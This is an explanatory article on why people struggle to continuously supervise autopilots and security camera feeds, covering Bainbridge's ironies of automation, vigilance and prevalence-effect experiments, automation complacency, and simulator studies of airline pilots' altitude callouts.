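# Why people cannot continuously supervise autopilots and security cameras, and what designers do instead

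## What continuous supervision asks of a person

Continuous supervision means watching an automatic system or a set of camera feeds without a break, ready to step in. Airlines depend on it whenever an autopilot flies a passenger aircraft, and city councils, railways and police forces depend on it when they assign staff to watch security cameras. Carmakers have since asked drivers to supervise their cars in the same way. Some companies now ask it of people who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. Each of these uses depends on someone with little to do but watch to notice when something goes wrong and do the right thing in time.

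### An airliner in cruise

Several hours into an ocean crossing, the autopilot is holding the altitude and steering along the route, and the autothrottle is setting the engine power. The two pilots don't touch the controls. They check the displays against the flight plan, answer the radio and wait. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a working group of airline, manufacturer, union and government specialists, compares this part of the job to watching paint dry.

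An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to reach or hold a value the pilot has chosen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook chapter *Automated Flight Control* describes the simple kind in most small aircraft, which controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank of the wings). It can hold a heading and an altitude on its own, or fly a programmed course using steering from a navigation system. An airliner also has a flight management system, an onboard computer that combines data from other systems and helps the pilots control the aircraft's path sideways and vertically.

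A mode is the rule that the autopilot is following at a given moment. *Automatic Flight*, a guide to airliner systems, explains that a pilot can set a heading, speed, rate of descent or altitude, and the aircraft adjusts its attitude and thrust to match. Other modes make the aircraft follow the path stored in the flight management system. A small display shows which modes are active, and pilots have to keep reading it because a mode can change without anyone meaning it to. In March 2013, the crew of an Airbus A321 thought they had put the aircraft back on its programmed descent, but it had switched to a mode that holds a rate of descent. Both pilots were busy with a discussion, and they crossed a point at 14,000 feet instead of the required 15,000 to 16,000, according to their report, which the Flight Safety Foundation reprints.

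The crew divides the work into two roles. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the aircraft's path at any given time. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying", until the FAA argued in 2003 that a title should describe what a pilot does. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying still controls the aircraft when the autopilot is engaged, and both pilots must remain able to fly it by hand. In cruise, then, the pilot flying supervises the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring supervises both the autopilot and the pilot flying.

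### A wall of camera pictures

Cameras in streets, stations and car parks send video to a control room, where a wall of screens shows some of the feeds. Software may show the rest in rotation. From a desk, the operator can bring up any camera's picture on a larger screen, turn the camera and zoom in. Recorders store the footage for later. An operator who sees a fight, or a person on a railway line, can do little except alert someone else, such as a guard, the police or a train controller.

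For some of their work, security camera operators get a telephone or radio call telling them where to look. The rest is continuous supervision, in which they watch without being told where or when anything will happen. Its difficulty depends partly on the camera-to-operator ratio, the number of feeds for which each operator on duty is responsible. An operator can be responsible for many more feeds than the wall displays, so published recommendations on how many pictures one person should watch address only part of the load.

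### Four reasons why supervision can be impractical

When almost nothing happens, attention fades, and people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and the Flight Safety Foundation concludes from research in cognitive science that it sets in however hard a person tries. Cruise flight is an almost pure example. Security camera monitoring is a less obvious one because there is plenty of movement in a city at night, but the events that matter are still rare, and the other movement makes them no easier to find.

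Even an operator whose attention never fades can miss incidents when there are too many channels to watch. An operator who looks at 20 pictures in strict rotation, for three seconds each, takes 60 seconds to complete a round. Even if the operator notices everything in the picture under view, a ten-second incident will be seen only if it begins within a particular 13 seconds of that minute, so the operator catches about 22 per cent of such incidents. In general the chance is (*d* + *v*)/(*n* × *v*), where *d* is the length of the incident, *v* the length of each look and *n* the number of pictures, as long as the incident is shorter than the gap between looks. With 100 pictures it falls to about 4 per cent. Real operators do better than a strict rotation because they favour some cameras and catch movement from the corner of an eye, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that detailed vision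 covers a cone only about two degrees wide. In the cockpit this problem is mild in cruise and becomes serious in the descent, when the two pilots must also reprogram the flight management system, answer air traffic control and look for other aircraft.

Some events are over before a person can respond. A flight crew usually has time to work out what is happening at cruising altitude, but may not close to the ground. Colgan Air Flight 3407, which stalled and crashed in New York State in 2009, lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds without the crew recognising it. A camera operator has even less time, because a guard has to travel to the scene. Someone may snatch a bag in less time than it takes to pick up the radio. Even an operator who watched perfectly could then help follow the thief or secure the recording, but could seldom prevent the theft.

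Losing skill through lack of practice is mainly a problem for pilots. They fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually at takeoff and landing, and the FAA lists the loss of manual flying skill as a potential vulnerability that appears in operational, accident and incident data. Camera operators steer the cameras themselves every day, but they may get worse at recognising a kind of incident that comes up only once in several years.

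These difficulties need different remedies. A shorter watch would help a bored operator, but not one who has three seconds to react to a failure. Hiring more operators would give each one fewer camera feeds to cover, but would not make the work less boring.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why automation produces such jobs is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process industries such as power generation, with some examples from flight decks. Barry Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one might expect.

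Bainbridge began with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so want to remove him. She objected that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. She had no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that are hard to interpret.

Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

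A person who takes over from automation needs abilities that it has left unused. An experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that without practice, the experienced operator drifts towards the beginner's level. Knowledge for diagnosing faults also fades, since people easily retrieve only what they use often. She described a third, shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a sense of what the plant is doing and is about to do. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has no time to do this. They are also called to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

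Bainbridge took Norman Mackworth's early laboratory work to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm would therefore have to do the basic watching, and somebody would have to notice when the alarm stopped working. The operator is unlikely to notice, because people do not closely check equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since they can copy down numbers without taking them in.

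Bainbridge's last premise is that the owner installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check it. A computer can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to tell good decisions from bad ones. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need the operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

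Later researchers use two different terms for parts of this argument. Automation complacency means checking an automatic system too little because it has usually worked. Being out of the loop means no longer being aware enough of what a system is doing to take over well. The operator who copies numbers into a log without noticing them is checking on schedule but is still out of the loop. Complacency also differs from the vigilance decrement because it grows with the machine's good record and can affect a pilot in the first minute of a shift. It may grow partly because lapses usually have no visible consequences. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that the aircraft nearly always levels off at the altitude the crew set, and it does so whether or not anyone is watching. A pilot whose attention slips during a manual landing, however, finds out at once.

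### Which premises can be tested

Four of Bainbridge's premises are factual claims about people that experiments can test: people pay less attention to a quiet display over time, check a machine less when it has a good record, lose skills they don't use, and take over badly when they have only been watching. Her account of designers' attitudes is a historical claim that may be true of some projects and not others. Her claim that people get the tasks left over from automation is nearly true by definition in any partly automated system.

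A person can sometimes check a machine that performs better than they do. A pilot can see that the aircraft is 500 feet below its assigned altitude without repeating the autopilot's calculations. The FAA recommends this kind of check, in which pilots ask whether a system's output makes sense. But Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is too large to correct. Whether supervision is possible therefore depends on how early a fault becomes visible and how much time then remains to respond. Both can be measured for a given system.

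The evidence was already mixed when Bainbridge wrote. Strauch cites an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. But Bainbridge herself reported a study by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young that found better overall control by hand when there was only one thing to control, and better control with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from one leading journal, describes the same trade-off, in which more automation lowers the workload people feel but also reduces their awareness and makes them more likely to miss failures. That may well be worthwhile for a crew in a crowded descent, but it is harder to justify in cruise, where there is little workload left to remove.

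Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to cameras. An ordinary camera doesn't replace an operator or make decisions, so the person watching doesn't have to check a machine that performs better than they do, and has no control skills to lose. Their difficulties are staying attentive and having many pictures to watch. The rest of the argument applies once an operator depends on video analytics, software that examines the feeds and raises an alert when it detects a specified kind of event, because someone has to notice when the software misses something.

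### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory experiments are best at isolating what causes misses (real events that go unreported) and false alarms (reports of events that did not happen). Experimenters decide when each event occurs, so they can count every error, and they can change one condition at a time to see its effect. But the participants are often not professionals, and missing a signal endangers no one. Simulator studies come much closer to the real task by putting trained pilots in a realistic cockpit and planting faults in the equipment. The pilots still know that someone is observing them, though, and may well expect a fault.

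Crash investigations show, often second by second, what happens when supervision fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that involved crew error, and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Such figures cannot show how often pilots monitor poorly, because crash investigations leave out flights on which the crew noticed the problem and avoided a crash.

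Observing ordinary work helps to fill this gap. In an archive of more than 15,000 observed airline flights, also cited in the Flight Safety Foundation guide, crews rated "poor" at monitoring before takeoff averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors, compared with 0.7 for crews rated "good". According to the guide, fatigue or overload could cause both the poor monitoring and the errors. The same observers also rate the monitoring and record the errors, so a bad impression of a crew could affect both. Field studies of camera control rooms likewise show what operators do on a real shift, but a researcher in the room may not know about events that everyone missed on the other screens.

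Trials of deployed systems test whether a replacement for continuous watching works better than the watching did, so they are the most direct guide for someone choosing equipment. Their results depend heavily on the site, how often real events occur there, and whether anyone kept an independent record of the events that both the software and the operator missed.

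## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small blips that indicated a submarine. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more blips as a shift went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The air force needed to know how long a shift should last.

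Mackworth studied the problem in a laboratory by replacing the radar screen with a kind of clock. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 skips in each half-hour. Shalev puts the 12 within 20 minutes, which would leave ten minutes of each half-hour with none. By either account, at most one step in a hundred was a skip.

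Among participants who watched for two hours without a break, the detection rate dropped by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies. Later studies found a similarly modest loss. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the attentional loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Signals that moved, like the clock's pointer, produced a larger loss, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. If he was right, results from Mackworth's clock somewhat overstate how much attention alone declines. Teichner also complained that averaging results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the decline.

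Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered completely. Waiting for a telephone message while watching the clock lowered a second group's performance overall, but when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, they suddenly detected many more skips. Mackworth told a third group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals when it did, but this made no difference.

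The telephone call may have helped by encouraging people or by interrupting them. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count it as an interruption and note that merely urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Giving participants feedback on their performance did reduce the decrement, and sometimes removed it.

### Poorer detection or greater caution

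A person can detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on for either of two reasons, and counting detections does not show which. In the early 1960s, psychologists began using signal detection theory to separate the two reasons. The theory assumes that each look at a display gives the watcher some evidence that a signal is there. The strength of this evidence varies from look to look, following a bell curve when there is no signal and a second bell curve of the same width, but further up the scale, when there is one. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

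The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the watcher's sensitivity, written d′. It describes how well the person can tell signals from everything else. The threshold, usually called the criterion, describes how much evidence the person wants before reporting anything. If *H* is the share of signals correctly reported (the hits) and *F* is the share of non-signals wrongly reported (the false alarms), then

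d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold lies at −*z*(*F*), counted from the centre of the no-signal curve.

Suppose a watcher begins with 80 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms, and hits later drop to 60 per cent. The result of the calculation depends heavily on what happens to the false alarm rate.

| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Threshold |
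| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| Later, more cautious | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Later, less sensitive | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| Later, not attending a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 | 1.78 |

In the second row, the watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but wants stronger evidence to report a signal. This can be sensible. Half an hour at Mackworth's clock contains about 1,800 steps, of which 12 are signals. A watcher who moves from the first row to the second misses two or three more signals but raises about 70 fewer false alarms.

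The third row shows a real loss of sensitivity. The fourth shows a person who is just as sensitive and as willing to report as at the start, but who spends a quarter of the time looking elsewhere or thinking about something else. For this person, the formula wrongly gives lower sensitivity and greater caution.

Each case calls for a different remedy. An employer can make a cautious watcher less cautious by asking them to report doubtful cases and accepting more false alarms. That won't help a watcher who has become less sensitive and needs a stronger or longer signal. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, researchers abruptly made the sounds louder halfway through a watch, and people detected more signals for the rest of it. Someone who isn't looking at the screen needs a break, or an alarm that can get their attention wherever it is, because a brighter picture won't help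 them.

### Which of these happens during a long watch

The first two experiments to apply signal detection theory to watchkeeping, both published in 1963, had different results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers became more cautious about reporting a signal as the watch went on. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor, who used a clock hand that moved continuously and occasionally paused, found that sensitivity fell, meaning that watchers became less able to tell a pause from normal movement.

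Raja Parasuraman later tried to work out which tasks reduce sensitivity. His participants heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could detect without remembering earlier sounds. The others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Everyone became more cautious as the session went on, but sensitivity fell only in people who had to compare sounds from memory at the faster rate. In 1995, however, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in the great majority, including many where Parasuraman's results predicted none.

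But part of that loss of sensitivity may come from the way researchers calculate it. In most of these experiments, people make hardly any false alarms from the start. If they then become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely decrease, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tested this in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016). Participants read a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers added some animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. The usual calculation, which included all the words, showed a loss of sensitivity. When the researchers included only the targets and the animals that resembled them, the loss disappeared, but participants still became more cautious.

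Klein and Feltmate think that Thomson and his colleagues ignored too much earlier research to justify dismissing sensitivity losses altogether. They recommend repeating the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid the problem. One such method varies the signal's strength. A person who has become less sensitive still notices a very strong signal, but a person who has stopped attending misses it. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) and found greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, later studies with the same approach confirmed only the caution and the lapses.

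The lapses are the more worrying finding for display designers, because they mean a watcher can miss a large, obvious event. Designers therefore cannot assume that watchers will notice a dangerous failure just because it is conspicuous.

### Why rare targets are missed even in a short search

People can also miss rare things even when they have not been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked participants to look for tools among overlapping objects, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

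Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that most misses of rare targets were slips of the finger by people used to pressing the "no" key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they let participants take back an answer, and the prevalence effect disappeared. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test with more realistic baggage pictures in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009). Participants still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves, so slips of the finger explain the effect in easy searches but not in hard ones.

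Two studies of professionals produced results that seem to conflict but can both be right. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), David Gur and colleagues varied how often chest images contained an abnormality and found no significant change in the accuracy of the doctors reading them. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers there, compared with 12 per cent when half of the cases in a session were cancers. Gur's measure of accuracy reflects sensitivity and is designed to ignore the threshold, so it would not change if doctors had only become more reluctant to report an abnormality. Wolfe and his colleagues had concluded from their own laboratory experiments that rarity changes the threshold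 but not sensitivity.

The prevalence effect makes pilots and camera operators more likely to miss rare events than the vigilance decrement alone would suggest, because it is present from the first minute and a fresh shift does not remove it. We cannot infer the size of the effect in those jobs from the original experiment, because its lowest prevalence was one case in a hundred and serious autopilot failures are much rarer.

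### Watching a machine that usually works

In the experiments so far, people look for the signal themselves, whereas someone supervising an automatic system has to notice when the system has missed one.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants used a simple computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed one, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

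People became complacent when their system's reliability stayed constant. They detected about 33 per cent of its failures, while people whose system's reliability kept changing detected about 82 per cent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

The researchers then removed the steering and fuel management, leaving the gauges as the only task. Participants now detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So a good record stopped people from checking only when they also had other work, and it would be reasonable for them to attend to the tasks that no machine was doing. This kind of complacency should therefore be worst when the crew is busy, as in a descent, while the ordinary vigilance decrement should be worst in cruise.

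One objection is that the automatic system in this experiment failed often, so participants had many chances to learn what a failure looked like. In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, which is closer to how rarely real equipment fails. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

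Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton applied the method to cars in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes and watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, among many stopped safely. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer of the hazards and took longer to respond to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. The hazards were much more frequent than on a real road.

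### Theories of the decline

Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that a long watch is tiring, even though the person does little, because it uses up mental resources faster than the person can replace them. They cited ratings like those of Greenlee's drivers, and measurements showing that blood flow to the brain declines along with performance during a watch.

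Other psychologists think people still have the capacity but use it for something else. On the mind-wandering account, a dull task leaves attention free to drift to private thoughts. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a version of this in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), in which a person's total resources stay constant but control over them weakens, so daydreams take a growing share. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argue in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013) that the feeling of effort reflects the value of the other things a person could be doing with the same mental capacity. Someone who watches a clock hand for an hour and sees almost nothing happen has good reason to turn to something else.

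These accounts make different predictions about what should restore performance. If resources have run out, rest should help much more than another demanding task. If the person has merely lost interest or drifted away, almost any change might help. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras found support for the second view in *Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused* (2011), where two short switches to a different task were enough to prevent the decline. William Helton and Paul Russell disagreed in *Rest is best* (2015). They interrupted a visual watch with either complete rest or other tasks, including a second watch for letters and digits. Complete rest worked best, which fits the depletion account.

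A simple form of that account does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since a call would be unlikely to restore an exhausted supply. A defender can reply that people keep a reserve and use it when they see a reason to. But an account that allows for such a reserve is hard to distinguish from one based on motivation.

Animal experiments suggest that a general drop in arousal, something more basic than exhaustion or boredom with the task, may partly explain the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe a decline in jumping spiders that looks much like the human one, and caffeine reduced it. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine reversed the decline in rats. Recent measurements of people at work give the arousal explanation some support. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested professional drivers before and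 after an hour-long memory task meant to tire them. Heart-rate variability and breathing changed in ways that suggest lower arousal, both in a simulator and on a real train. Brain activity and blinking showed no clear pattern. The result is preliminary because the study tested only 14 drivers in the simulator and six on the train.

The two reviews from 2025 leave the question open. Hemmerich and colleagues say the field still lacks a theory that covers the decrement's different forms. Klein and Feltmate expect there will never be a single explanation, because several causes operate at once, in proportions that vary by task. Their view seems the most plausible, since caution, lapses and low arousal can each occur without the others. Employers do not need to wait for a settled theory, though, because researchers have tested several remedies directly.

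### Breaks, test signals and acknowledgement buttons

Breaks are the best-supported remedy. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate report an experiment in which people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded to the lights more slowly over time. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both effects were much smaller. Such pauses would be easy to arrange in a control room with two operators. On a flight deck or in a car, a break only works if a second person or a machine can keep watch during it.

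A second approach is to insert artificial signals among the real ones, so that the watcher has something to find. This should help, because people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and the National Academies cite several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals still performed better after the signals became rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Several attempts to make people less reluctant to report rare targets failed, but short retraining periods worked. In these periods, targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. They then kept a better threshold for reporting targets through the long stretches when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

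The feedback is probably essential, since a watcher who never learns that a signal was a test, or that he missed it, has no reason to change. A supervisor can give feedback on an inserted picture because somebody knows the right answer. This seems harder to do with a live autopilot, because a convincing test would mean showing the crew a false fault while they fly passengers.

Acknowledgement devices are the cheapest and weakest remedy. A train may have a dead-man pedal that the driver must hold down or release from time to time, or a system that requires a button press at intervals. If the driver doesn't respond, the device treats them as asleep or incapacitated. Bosch and colleagues cite early experiments and operational studies showing that drivers learn to respond automatically, and so keep working the device correctly after their vigilance and awareness of the situation have declined.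 Bainbridge objected to written logs for the same reason.

Bosch and her colleagues also expected tired drivers to miss more activations of the dead man's handle. None of their behavioural measures showed a clear sign of fatigue, even though heart rate and breathing did. An acknowledgement device is still worth fitting because it can stop a train whose driver has collapsed, but it cannot show that a driver who is awake is watching the signals. The same weakness should affect any system that requires a routine movement unrelated to what the person is supposed to watch.

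### How far the results carry over to real jobs

Most participants in these experiments were novices. In *Signal Detection and Decision Interval* (1965), for example, housewives watched a clock on television monitors after about three minutes of practice with ten signals. Teichner thought that experiments in this field generally gave people far too little practice, and that repeated sessions might improve their technique but reduce their motivation.

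Experience may reduce the decrement considerably. The National Academies describe an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until they could do it without conscious effort. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. The same could well be true of a camera operator who instantly recognises the start of a fight. But this kind of practice requires seeing the event hundreds of times, so even an experienced pilot is nearly a novice at detecting a failure that happens once in a career.

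The signals are artificial too. A skipped step lasts an instant and always looks the same, and the watcher knows exactly what to look for. An autopilot in the wrong mode gives the crew longer to notice, because the altitude keeps drifting. Broadbent later concluded that detection does not decline for signals that stay on the display. But a real failure may take a form nobody has described to the crew, and a theft on camera can look like someone picking up their own bag. Experiments with trained pilots in simulators, and with people watching several camera feeds, address some of these differences.

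The rarity of real equipment failures is the hardest condition to reproduce in the laboratory. Mackworth's participants saw a signal every two or three minutes on average. In the complacency experiment of 1993, even the more reliable version of the automatic system missed about one malfunction in eight. Researchers use such high rates because they cannot measure a detection rate for someone who sees no signals. Molloy and Parasuraman avoided this problem by using one failure per session and counting how many people noticed it, but their participants still met a failure within half an hour of starting. Participants' inexperience and the fleeting signals probably make performance worse in the laboratory than in real supervision. The high failure rates have the opposite effect, since both the prevalence effect and complacency should grow as failures become rarer.

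## Simulator studies of airline pilots

### Missed altitude callouts

Unlike most people in laboratory experiments, airline pilots have years of practice at watching the displays on which a failure would appear. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots did an ordinary monitoring task. The seven captains and nine first officers had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. They worked at a NASA research centre, in a full-motion simulator of a type that airlines use for training and testing.

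Casner and Schooler tested pilots on altitude callouts because these occur on every flight and airline training departments treat them as a sign of how well a pilot monitors in general. When an aircraft climbs or descends to an assigned altitude, or leaves one, the pilot monitoring must announce it so that both pilots know what the aircraft is doing. Airlines added these callouts to their procedures after a distracted crew let Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 descend into the Florida Everglades in 1972.

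Each pilot acted as pilot monitoring on two arrivals and one approach. During an arrival, the aircraft descends through a published series of altitudes, so the pilot becomes responsible for the next callout as soon as the last one is over. During an approach, air traffic control assigns one altitude at a time, and the crew waits for the next. Another airline pilot, working for the researchers, sat in the other seat and did whatever the participant asked but volunteered no help.

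The pilots missed 35 of the 142 required callouts, or 25 per cent. Fifteen of the 16 pilots missed at least one.

Pilots were much more likely to miss a callout when they were doing something else, such as talking to air traffic control or operating the equipment. They made 93 of 113 callouts (82 per cent) when they were only monitoring, but 11 of 26 (42 per cent) when they were busy with another task. An airline can't forbid these tasks, because most of them are part of the pilot monitoring's job. The pilots also don't seem to have scheduled the tasks around the callouts. They were busy on 19 per cent of the occasions when a callout was due, close to the 22 per cent of moments when they were busy in samples taken throughout the flight. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots may not have been free to postpone a task someone else had requested, or may have overestimated their ability to do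 two things at once.

A missed callout is much less serious than a missed emergency. A pilot who says nothing may still know the altitude, and an autopilot will usually level off at the right height anyway. Many real emergencies also set off an alarm. But the callouts were easier to catch than a real failure in one respect, because the pilots knew they were coming. A crew has no reason to expect a slow loss of airspeed, which all four pilots in the cockpit of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 failed to notice in 2013. The 25 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that experienced pilots have frequent lapses, but not of how often they would miss a dangerous failure.

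### Why performance did not decline

Casner and Schooler found no significant difference in how often pilots missed the first, second and third callouts of each flight segment. If the vigilance decrement were the main problem, pilots should have missed more of the later ones. Pilots were also at least as likely to be thinking about something other than the flight at the very start, before the aircraft had begun to descend, as they were later. The researchers suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely anything happens, which a novice in a laboratory needs time to learn.

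This result does not rule out a decline on a longer watch, because the segments averaged only 16.5 minutes. Casner and Schooler point out that laboratory studies usually find most of the decline within the first 15 minutes, but in Teichner's review the decline took about 35 minutes to finish. The study also had only about 47 callouts at each of the three positions. By a rough calculation that treats every callout as independent, the success rate would have had to fall by about 18 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A drop of about 10 per cent, like Mackworth's, could easily have gone undetected.

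The pilots' other tasks probably matter more than the short segments. These tasks were spread evenly through the flight, so a pilot seldom watched for more than a few minutes without interruption. Such interruptions prevent much of the decline in the laboratory, but in the simulator they also caused pilots to miss callouts. The decline could still appear in cruise, when pilots are interrupted less.

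### What pilots think about while they monitor

About every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind the pilots asked whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 114 of 318 times (36 per cent). The share was 43 per cent when they were neither talking nor operating anything, and 10 per cent when they were doing either. Extra duties therefore keep pilots' minds on the flight, but they also make pilots miss altitudes.

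A pilot's role also made a large difference. The participants flew two more arrivals as pilot flying, one of them with the highest level of automation. In that condition the autopilot does the flying and both pilots watch it, so the two roles look almost the same from outside. Yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts on 41 per cent of occasions as pilot monitoring and 21 per cent as pilot flying. They spent similar amounts of time on other tasks in both roles, so free time explains little of the gap. Whether the other pilot used the automation or flew by hand made no significant difference to how often the pilot monitoring reported unrelated thoughts. Casner and Schooler think that being the monitor may itself make a pilot feel less involved. If so, adding a second person to check the first will achieve less than an airline might hope, although studies of crew size are a better test of what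 that person contributes.

During arrivals, pilots made 53 of 58 callouts (91 per cent) when they next reported thinking about the flight, but 15 of 22 (68 per cent) when they next reported an unrelated thought. During approaches the pattern reversed. They made 16 of 23 callouts (70 per cent) when the next report was of thinking about the flight, and 12 of 13 (92 per cent) when it was of an unrelated thought. Casner and Schooler's explanation is that pilots on approach saved their daydreaming for the gaps between callouts. Their counts give this some support, since pilots on approach reported unrelated thoughts on 40 per cent of the occasions that fell in a gap and 21 per cent of those when a callout was coming up.

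These questions came after the callouts, so there is another possible explanation. A pilot who had just missed a callout might still have been sorting out the problem, while one who had just made it could relax. The approach result also depends on only 13 callouts followed by an unrelated thought.

Pilots were doing another task during nine of the 35 misses, thinking about something unrelated during eight, and doing both during six. Some of these 23 misses must have coincided with distraction by chance, since pilots were thinking about something else more than a third of the time anyway. The other 12 misses remain unexplained, but some may have involved distractions the researchers did not detect. They could not see a pilot doing mental arithmetic, for example, and a brief daydream could begin and end between two questions.

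In an earlier experiment, reported in *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) examined whether automation itself encourages daydreaming. They asked 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport, crossing one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. The pilots could use as much automation as they liked.

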